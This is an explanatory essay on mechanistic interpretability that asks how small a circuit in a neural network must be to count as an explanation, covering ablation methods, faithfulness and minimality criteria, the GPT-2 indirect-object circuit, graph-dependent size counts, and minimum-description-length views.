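# How Small Must a Mechanism Be Before It Counts as an Explanation?

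## What a circuit is and how its size is counted

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. One of its main forms of explanation is the circuit, a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour when the rest is switched off. Researchers first described circuits in image models and later in language models. A circuit is supposed to be easier to understand than the network it comes from, so its size matters. There are several ways to measure size, and they can give very different results for the same circuit.

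### The network as a graph

Most language models are transformers, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes in terms of a few repeated parts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens up to that point and brings over a weighted mix of their information. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

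Neither kind of part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention heads and $f$ the output of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the sum at the last token into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

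Every part adds its output to one sum, so the input to any part is the total of all the earlier parts' outputs. We can therefore draw the model as a computational graph. The parts are nodes, and an edge runs from each part to every later part that takes in its output. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of these nodes and edges.

### Twenty-six heads that pick a name

The circuit that researchers have studied most is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000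 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that appear to do something like this. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Two other classes supply the duplication signal by another route, and one class makes the correct answer less likely. The last class, the backup name movers, takes over the copying only if the regular name movers stop working.

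Wang and colleagues left every MLP running alongside the 26 heads but did not study the MLPs, although the model fails the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

### Switching parts off

To test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers keep it running and ablate everything else, meaning they replace the other parts' outputs with values that carry no useful information about the input. Three kinds of replacement are common.

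Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. This is simple, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts may depend on the output's usual level. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over some set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so the replacement kept the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not which name was repeated. An average can still be a value the model never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that all lie on a circle, whose mean is the circle's empty centre. Resample ablation avoids this by using the part's actual output on another input, often a corrupted version of the same sentence.

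All three replacements can hurt the model's performance for reasons other than lost information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, where the model loses information it needed, from spoofing, where the replacement gives later components false information. They searched for the constant replacement that hurts performance least and compared the remaining loss with the loss under the usual methods. For the median component on IOI, the remaining loss was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. By these figures, spoofing accounts for most of the loss that the usual methods measure.

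The choice of replacement also changes which parts belong in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a toy transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is not in doubt. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact, so the circuit's size differs by one edge between the two tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a related difference between tests. Its circuits passed a test that used mean ablation, but a test that used resampled values was much harder to satisfy.

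### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, and researchers still use them.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a common formula:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

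Here $m$ is a score such as the logit gap, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0 and one that matches the model scores 1. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison and found that their 26 heads recovered 87% of the model's logit gap. Miller and colleagues re-scored the same circuit under other seemingly reasonable choices, such as ablating edges instead of nodes, and got results ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

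A score above 100% means the circuit outperforms the intact model, which is not always a good result. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads reached a margin of +0.89 on a task where the intact model reached +0.55. That is good if the aim is to find parts that help with the task, but as a description of what the model does, the circuit overshoots by more than half. Even a perfect match only shows that the outputs agree. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can agree with the model on a given input while computing a very different function.

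A circuit is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the behaviour. Suppose a model has two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. To detect such omissions, researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit gap fell by only 5% because the backups took over. Their circuit includes the backups, and it passed the test when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit gap differ from the model's by 3.09, nearly as much as the whole original gap of 3.56.

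A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. There are several versions of this criterion, and the strictest requires that no smaller faithful circuit exists. Wang and colleagues used a weaker one. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing the head too would change the logit gap. They found such a set for every head, and the change was always at least 1% of the original gap.

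If the "circuit" is the entire network, $C$ equals $N$ in the formula above, so the score is exactly 1. Completeness holds as well, since removing the same parts from two copies of one network leaves two identical networks. Miller and colleagues, crediting Lee Sharkey, call the entire network "trivially optimal" on both counts. But nobody would accept a copy of a model as an explanation of it, so faithfulness alone cannot distinguish the two. Of the three criteria, only minimality counts against the copy, because most behaviours don't need every part of the model. Minimality is a claim about size, so testing it requires deciding what to count.

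### The same circuit as a large or a small share

The IOI circuit contains 26 of 144 attention heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position, and most of the circuit's heads matter at only one or two positions.

Counts of edges differ even more. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) draws GPT-2 small as a graph with 2,041 edges, while *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) draws the same model with 32,491. Both treat each head as a separate source of information and each MLP as one unit. The difference comes from how they draw the inputs to attention. The coarser graph gives each attention layer a single input that its 12 heads share. The finer graph gives each head three inputs of its own: a query and a key, which together set how much weight each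 token gets, and a value, which sets what the head copies. Each attention layer therefore has 36 inputs instead of one.

| Edges leading into | Senthil Kumar's graph | Elimadi's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 870 | 31,320 (36 × 870) |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Final output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 2,041 | 32,491 |

A circuit of 2,000 edges is therefore 98% of the coarser graph and 6% of the finer one. The percentages differ because each edge into attention in the coarser graph is a bundle of 36 edges in the finer one. A coarse circuit that keeps 2,000 edges and drops 41 has between 31,015 and 32,450 edges when redrawn in the finer graph. That is at least 95% of the total, so the circuit is a near-copy of the model. A 2,000-edge circuit in the finer graph, by contrast, leaves out most of the connections. Its edges could all fall within 56 of the 870 bundles or be spread over all of them,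 and the edge count alone does not determine which.

Other ways of drawing the graph give different edge totals. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) keeps only the 28,512 links from one head to another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, draw a separate copy of each edge for each token position, so the total grows with the length of the sentence. The model and its behaviour are the same in every case, so a circuit's size as a percentage of edges is meaningful only if the reader knows which graph was used.

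A small percentage of a model's graph can still be far more edges than anyone could read through. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models handle gender, uses models with seven and eight billion parameters, in which 10,000 edges are under 1% of the graph.

Mueller and colleagues propose measuring circuit size by a weighted edge count. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one dimension of its output counts as including the corresponding fraction of those edges. This lets circuits made of whole heads be compared in size with circuits made of single neurons, though someone still has to choose the graph that defines the edges.

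### Three things called size

Even with the graph fixed, people use "small" for three properties of a circuit: how much of the graph it covers, how long a description of what it does has to be, and how much work it takes to check or use.

A subgraph's size is its number of nodes or edges. This count leaves out what happens inside each node, as Senthil Kumar notes about his own counts. For example, an MLP in GPT-2 small counts as one node but has about 4.7 million weights. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar complaint about the IOI circuit, whose two dozen or so heads have 64 channels each, and contrasts it with newer circuits made of half a dozen individual channels and neurons.

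The length of a circuit's description doesn't always match its number of components. One sentence would cover a hundred heads that all did nothing but copy the previous token, while a single MLP that stored thousands of unrelated facts would need thousands of sentences. The three-step procedure for IOI is very short, but it summarizes what the heads achieve together, and a description of how each head does its part would be much longer. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand some of those details, including why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

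The work of checking grows fastest. A full test of completeness goes through every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample them. Senthil Kumar reports that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and a circuit of 400 edges has $2^{400}$, too many for any computer to check. A short description of the circuit does not make this test easier, because the number of subsets depends only on the number of parts.

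Researchers also hold five main views about which of these properties, if any, makes a mechanism explanatory. On the first, the best explanation is the smallest circuit that is still faithful, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines several grades of "smallest". On the second, it is the accurate account that takes the fewest bits to write down, an idea that *Interpretability as Compression* borrows from information theory. On the third, a mechanism explains a behaviour if knowing it shortens a proof of how the model performs. A commenter on Sharkey's *Sparsify* (2024) put this view forward by asking what was wrong with "proof" as the definition of explanation. On the fourth, size matters less than whether states of the network match the variables of an algorithm, which Mueller and colleagues test by changing both and comparing the results. On the fifth, a mechanism is judged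 by whether people who know it can predict what the model will do in cases they have not seen.

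## The view that the smallest faithful circuit explains best

Most researchers in the field prefer the smaller of two circuits that reproduce a behaviour equally well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this a common convention and cites seven papers that follow it. On this view, explaining a behaviour means removing every component that the behaviour doesn't need.

The preference for small circuits is reasonable because each needless part takes effort to study and can be misinterpreted. An attention head that contributes nothing to a task still attends to something in every sentence, so someone who studies it as part of the circuit may attribute to it a role it doesn't have.

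A small circuit is also easier to act on. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that if a circuit has no spare parts, ablating any part of it breaks its behaviour. Otherwise, the behaviour may survive the ablation.

Finally, size limits which checks researchers can run. They can test a 13-edge circuit for completeness on all 8,192 of its subsets, but a 400-edge circuit has $2^{400}$ subsets, so they can test only a sample and may miss failures.

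### How Wang and colleagues scored minimality

The minimality score that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit measures how much one head $v$ matters once some set $K$ of other heads is gone:

$$\left| \, m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \, \right|.$$

Here $m$ is the average logit gap, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the heads in $K$ ablated. Each head needs only one $K$ that gives it a high score.

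The set $K$ is there to handle redundancy. If two identical circuits ran in parallel, neither would look necessary, because removing a part from one changes nothing while the other still works. Taking $K$ to be one of the two circuits shows that the other matters.

For most heads, Wang and colleagues took $K$ from the head's own class. For some they made a more particular choice. These are five of the 26 results, with each head numbered by layer and position:

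| Head tested | Heads removed first | Gap before | Gap after | Change, as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token head 0.1 | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| S-inhibition head 8.10 | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| Induction head 5.8, which helps detect the repeated name | The two heads that work against the right answer | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
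| Name mover 9.6 | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| Backup name mover 9.0 | All name movers and the heads that work against the right answer | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

The duplicate token and S-inhibition heads clearly matter. The evidence for the heads in the last two rows is weaker. Removing name mover 9.6 raised the gap, and the head passes only because the score measures just the size of the change. Backup head 9.0 passes on a change of 0.04, in a circuit that had already lost most of its ability to do the task. Wang and colleagues say that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

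Wang and colleagues also compared their circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup heads, the heads that work against the right answer, and a few others. The simpler circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full one, and its logit gap is within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's is off by 0.46. By size and faithfulness alone, the 13-head circuit is the better explanation. They still preferred the larger circuit, which is the best known in the field, because the smaller one is easy to prove incomplete. When they removed heads from both the model and the 13-head circuit, at random or a class at a time, the model's performance fell much less than the circuit's.

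### Four grades of minimality

"Minimal" can mean several things, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* separates four of them. All four start from a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the circuit's output stays within some tolerance of the model's. A faithful circuit is then

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful;
- locally minimal if removing any single part makes it unfaithful;
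- subset-minimal if removing any set of parts, of whatever size, makes it unfaithful;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the graph has fewer parts.

A toy network with six nodes shows how they differ. Its inputs are two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output is the XOR of all six nodes, written $\oplus$, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

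Any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, $v_4$ and $v_5$ cancel, and $v_6$ is always 0. Only $v_1$ remains, so the network outputs $x_2$. Removing a node means leaving it out of the XOR. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

| Circuit | Highest grade it reaches | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| All six nodes | Quasi-minimal | $v_6$ can go |
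| $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ | Locally minimal | $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
| $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | Locally minimal | $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
| $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | Subset-minimal | $\{v_1\}$ is smaller |
| $\{v_1\}$ | Cardinally minimal | |

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* presents the five-node circuit as only quasi-minimal. By the paper's own definition, the circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one node changes the output. Without $v_1$, the other four nodes cancel and the output is always 0. Removing any other node leaves its partner uncancelled. The full network, by contrast, is only quasi-minimal.

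The two weaker grades therefore allow the "circuit" to be the whole network, which minimality was supposed to rule out. The six-node network is quasi-minimal as it stands, and without $v_6$ the whole network would be locally minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also constructs networks with any number of cancelling pairs, in which removing any single node does damage although one hidden node would be enough, so a locally minimal circuit can be 100% of the network at any size.

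*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* finds the same weakness in the minimality score, one of the IOI criteria. In its example, node A does the task alone, while a second node always outputs −1 and a third always outputs +1. The whole three-node network passes as faithful, complete and minimal, and so does A by itself. Merging the −1 and +1 nodes into one leaves the computation unchanged, but the whole network is no longer minimal, because the merged node contributes nothing. A finer graph should make it easier to find parts to discard, but in this case it makes it harder.

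### The smallest circuit and the one that runs

The XOR network also raises a problem for the strongest grade. The smallest faithful circuit, $\{v_1\}$, takes the answer directly from the input. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes the same answer differently, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. The network itself runs all six nodes and combines them, rather than using either method alone.

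Removing $v_2$ from the network changes the output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is wrong on two of the four inputs. Someone who took $\{v_1\}$ to be the mechanism, and concluded that the other nodes are idle, would have expected no change. Removing $v_1$ instead makes the network output 0 on every input, although someone who took $\{v_2, v_4\}$ to be the mechanism would have expected $v_1$ to be dispensable. Each circuit is a correct answer to which parts would be enough, but neither describes what happens when the whole network runs.

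The completeness test was meant to catch omissions like these, but it misses them here. Of the 64 subsets of the six nodes, 16 are faithful, and all 16 pass. The test removes the same nodes from the circuit and the network, and under XOR this changes both outputs in the same way. It also removes only nodes that belong to the circuit, so a test of $\{v_1\}$ never removes $v_2$.

Trained networks are unlikely to contain pairs of components that cancel exactly. But GPT-2 small has attention heads that make the right answer less likely while others make it more likely, and researchers have also found competing circuits for a single behaviour in real models. The smallest sufficient part of a network may describe what the network does, but its small size is not evidence that it does.

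### What each grade costs to find

Stronger grades take more faithfulness checks to reach. The method that needs the fewest checks puts the parts in some order and does a binary search. It removes the first half and checks whether the rest is still faithful. If it is, the method removes more parts, and if not, it restores some. It stops when the circuit is faithful but removing the next part would make it unfaithful. That part is the breaking point that quasi-minimality requires.

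A greedy search instead checks the parts one at a time and removes each one the circuit can do without. At some point during the first pass, the circuit is certain to be quasi-minimal. Repeating the passes until no more parts can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. The last two columns below show these counts for the coarser and finer graphs of GPT-2 small.

| Method | What it guarantees | Checks for $n$ parts | 2,041 edges | 32,491 edges |
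|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About $\log_2 n$ | 11 | 15 |
| One greedy pass | Visits a quasi-minimal circuit | $n$ | 2,041 | 32,491 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | Up to $n(n+1)/2$ | 2.1 million | 528 million |

None of these methods guarantees subset-minimality unless faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If it is monotonic, one greedy pass is enough. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR network, since $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not.

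To find the smallest faithful circuit, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also relies on monotonicity. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal makes the full network unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest collection of parts that meets this condition is the smallest faithful circuit. Even when only some of the blocking sets are known, the method gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In experiments on small image classifiers, some of the greedy circuits matched the lower bound computed from blocking sets of up to three parts, which proves that they were as small as possible.

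Such proofs won't be available in general. Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. They proved that their basic problem, finding a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the network on a given input, is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP.

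If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires ruling out a mismatch on every input. Matching the network on a few known inputs is easier than matching it everywhere, which is one reason a circuit can look faithful on a test set and fail elsewhere.

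The problem stays hard even for shallow networks. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so there is no general way to work out how likely a search is to find a good one. However, a fast algorithm can always find a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether one can find a subset-minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter.

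These are worst-case results, and a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They note that the single-input problems can be translated into satisfiability problems, for which good practical solvers exist. Still, the popular method of pruning one component at a time runs fast, so it probably doesn't solve the hard problem. They argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many superfluous parts. If the best explanation is the smallest faithful circuit, researchers usually won't know whether they have found it.

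### Smaller because the test was weaker

The smallest faithful circuit also depends on how demanding the test of faithfulness is. Most researchers test a circuit on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead certifies that the circuit's output stays close to the model's on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount per pixel.

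To do this, it joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in the region. The experiments compared 100 circuits from this method with 100 from ordinary sampling on each of four image datasets. The circuits were made up of neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns, for the other three datasets.

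| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits faithful across the region | Average size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

All the certified circuits are faithful across the region, because the search keeps only removals that pass the verifier's check. On average they are slightly larger than the sampled circuits, most of which stop matching the model somewhere close to the inputs on which they passed. The sampled circuits are smaller partly because they leave out components needed for nearby inputs.

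A second experiment varied the values that replace the ablated parts of the network, instead of the inputs. The verifier checked whether circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful for every value those parts could take over a region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset and the kind of ablation. Here the certified circuits were about the same size as the others, and smaller on MNIST (17 neurons against 19 or 20), so a stricter test doesn't always require a larger circuit.

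Certifying both properties together can also make faithfulness monotonic, which greedy search needs in order to reach subset-minimality. The proof requires that any state of one group of parts can occur alongside any state of the others. This condition is hard to meet because the later parts of a network compute their values from the earlier ones.

The main drawback of certification is the computation it requires. Finding one CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes with certification and a quarter of a second without it. Current verifiers work on moderately large image classifiers but have major difficulties with transformers, so nobody can yet certify a circuit in a large language model this way.

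### Testing published circuits for needless parts

For language models, researchers can use statistics instead. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether a circuit contains needless edges. Removing almost any edge changes the output a little, so it is hard to decide how small the change must be for an edge to count as needless.

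Their solution is to measure the effect of removing edges that are almost certainly useless. They add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the task score changes. Repeating this between 1,000 and 10,000 times gives a distribution of changes. They then remove each of the circuit's own edges in turn. An edge counts as needed if removing it has a larger effect than removing a random added edge more than 90% of the time. They presume that every edge meets this standard and reject one only on strong evidence, correcting for the number of edges tested. A circuit fails if they reject any of its edges.

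Shi and colleagues applied the test to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. Both passed, as did a circuit for induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) in a small two-layer model. The IOI circuit failed, as did a circuit for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The paper gives conflicting results for the sixth circuit, which predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The main results list it as passing, but an appendix lists it as failing, with fewer than half of its edges standing out from the random ones.

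They then removed edges from the failing circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without losing faithfulness. In the IOI circuit, faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they removed edges. This suggests that faithfulness is not monotonic there, and if it isn't, greedy pruning is not guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit.

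The IOI circuit passes Wang and colleagues' test of minimality but fails Shi and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues tested heads, could first remove any other heads they chose, and accepted changes as small as 1%. Shi and colleagues tested edges, removing them one at a time from the intact circuit and comparing the effect with that of random edges. A head can be necessary even if several of the edges attached to it are not.

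Despite the failures, these circuits aren't arbitrary, since both the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. Choosing the right edges evidently matters far more than having many of them, which supports the search for small circuits. But passing the test is only limited evidence that a circuit is minimal, because the test removes one edge at a time. This makes it a statistical version of local minimality, and a pair of edges that cancel each other would pass it.

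### No size is small enough by definition

None of these definitions sets a maximum size for a circuit. Quasi-, local and subset minimality depend on whether parts can be removed, and cardinal minimality requires the smallest faithful circuit, whatever its size. For example, suppose a network adds up a hundred numbers, with one node carrying each number. Every node matters, so if the outputs have to match exactly, the entire network is the smallest faithful circuit and is therefore minimal in the strongest sense.

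A looser tolerance might allow a smaller circuit, but its size would then depend partly on the tolerance someone chose. Techniques that yield much smaller circuits, such as Circuit Condensation and training models with sparse weights, don't supply a cut-off either.

Defenders of the view can reply that they never defined explanation by size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* says only that smaller circuits are "generally considered more interpretable". Adolfi and colleagues want short descriptions that help people answer questions about a network and intervene on it. On this reading, size is a proxy for interpretability and needs no threshold, because it only has to rank circuits that are equally faithful on the same graph.

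This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view more modest. Circuit size is a good proxy for ease of understanding only to the extent that people understand smaller circuits better, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts the convention without testing whether they do. The proxy fails for the network that adds a hundred numbers. Its smallest circuit has all hundred nodes, yet the sentence "it adds its inputs" is enough to explain what they do.

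## The view that an explanation is a shorter description

Some researchers judge an explanation by the length of its description, not by how many parts it has. They use the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 as a way to choose between hypotheses about the same data.

### Bits for the hypothesis and bits for the rest

The minimum description length (MDL) principle starts from the fact that we can use any regularity in data to write the data down in less space. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program prints it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly about as long as the sequence. The third looks random but has four times as many 0s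 as 1s. A code that uses fewer bits for 0s than for 1s shrinks it to about 7,200 bits.

The simplest version of MDL is a two-part code. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe it as a message: Alice sends Bob a hypothesis $H$, then sends whatever else he needs to recover the data $D$. The best hypothesis is the one that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

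where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to write down the data for someone who knows it. If the hypothesis gives every possible dataset a probability, then $L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so data that the hypothesis made likely take few bits to send.

Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which take many more bits to describe. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no errors, but its coefficients take many bits. The total description is usually shortest for a fairly simple curve with small errors.

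We can do the same calculation for an explanation of a neural network. The data are which of the two names GPT-2 small preferred in each of the 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI task. In the table, each character of text takes 8 bits and each weight takes 16.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The model prefers one of the two names" | 300 | 100,000 |
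| "The model prefers the name that occurs once" | 350 | 6,000 |
| A copy of the model's 124 million weights | 2 billion | 0 |

The vague story fits any outcome, so Bob still needs one bit per sentence. The rule in the middle row is right 99.3% of the time, and about 6,000 bits are enough to identify the 700 exceptions. The copy specifies every outcome, but it is by far the longest message.

The length of the copy is fixed, however, while the length of the exceptions grows with the data. At 0.06 bits per sentence, the copy would become the shorter message after about 33 billion sentences. Grünwald points out that the model MDL selects can become more complex as data accumulate. So MDL favors explanations whose size the data justify, even if they are not small.

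The copy also loses only if something shorter exists. For a network with no regularities, no complete description would be shorter than a copy. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) makes a technical correction to the usual statement of MDL, pointing out that a hypothesis that allows only the data themselves always reaches the minimal total length if any computer program can serve as a description. For the coin tosses, "it is exactly this sequence" takes 10,000 bits and leaves nothing to specify, while "it is some sequence of 10,000 bits" takes almost none and leaves 10,000 to specify, so both total about 10,000 bits. The paper proposes looking for a simple hypothesis among the descriptions of nearly minimal total length.

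The winning rule in the table doesn't mention any attention heads. If the data are only the model's outputs, MDL favours a good summary of the behaviour, which doesn't need to include a circuit. MDL can compare mechanisms only if the data also include information about the network's internals.

### What a list of edges leaves out

A circuit is a hypothesis about the inside of a network, and the obvious way to send one is to list its edges. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges. To name 20 of them, Alice needs

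$$\log_2 \binom{2041}{20} \approx 159 \text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose the circuit keeps 2,021 edges and drops 20. Alice can list the 20 dropped edges, which also takes 159 bits, so the edge list for a circuit with 99% of the edges is as long as for one with 1%. In both cases she needs at most 11 more bits to say how many edges the circuit has. The list is longest, at about 2,035 bits, when the circuit has half the edges, and it gets shorter as the circuit grows or shrinks from there.

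The difference lies in the bits needed to describe what the kept parts do. A part with no outgoing edge contributes nothing, so a 20-edge circuit has at most 20 working parts. The 2,021-edge circuit can include all 144 heads and 12 MLPs. If a 150-character sentence could describe each part, the small circuit would take at most 24,000 bits and the large one up to 187,200. If Alice sent the weights instead, a single head would take about 3 million bits.

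If Bob already has the model, as an auditor might, he can look up what any part does, so Alice only has to send the edge list. The shortest message is then "keep everything", which needs no list and fits perfectly. MDL rules out a copy of the model only if the message length includes the bits needed to describe what the parts do.

### Describing the activations

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey applied minimum description length (MDL) to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The data to be described were a model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary vectors features, and many of them match a recognizable concept.

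In their protocol, the sender runs the SAE on each token's activations and transmits which features are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder, which contains the dictionary, once. The receiver adds up the active features and gets back the original vector to within an agreed tolerance. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

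$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D),$$

because naming a feature takes $\log_2 D$ bits. Researchers usually train SAEs to be sparse, meaning that $L_0$ is low. But an SAE with fewer active features typically needs a larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy, and this makes each feature longer to name. The sparsest SAE is therefore not always the one with the shortest code.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways of sending the activations of GPT-2 small, with 7 bits per number:

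| What the sender transmits | Active numbers per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| One entry from a dictionary of every possible 128-token text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 |

They print 13,993 for the last row, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999, or 2,006. With that correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, though by a much smaller margin. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it captures 93% of the variance in the activations.

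The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, because they are spread over the whole dataset. For an ordinary SAE this makes little difference, because 25,000 features add only about 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. If the dictionary instead had one entry for each token in that dataset, naming an entry would take only 30 bits, so by the formula this lookup table would give a much shorter description than the SAE. But the entries themselves take another 5,376 bits per token, which makes the full description slightly longer than the raw activations. As with the edge lists, a short list of names is weak evidence of a short description unless the length of what they name is also counted.

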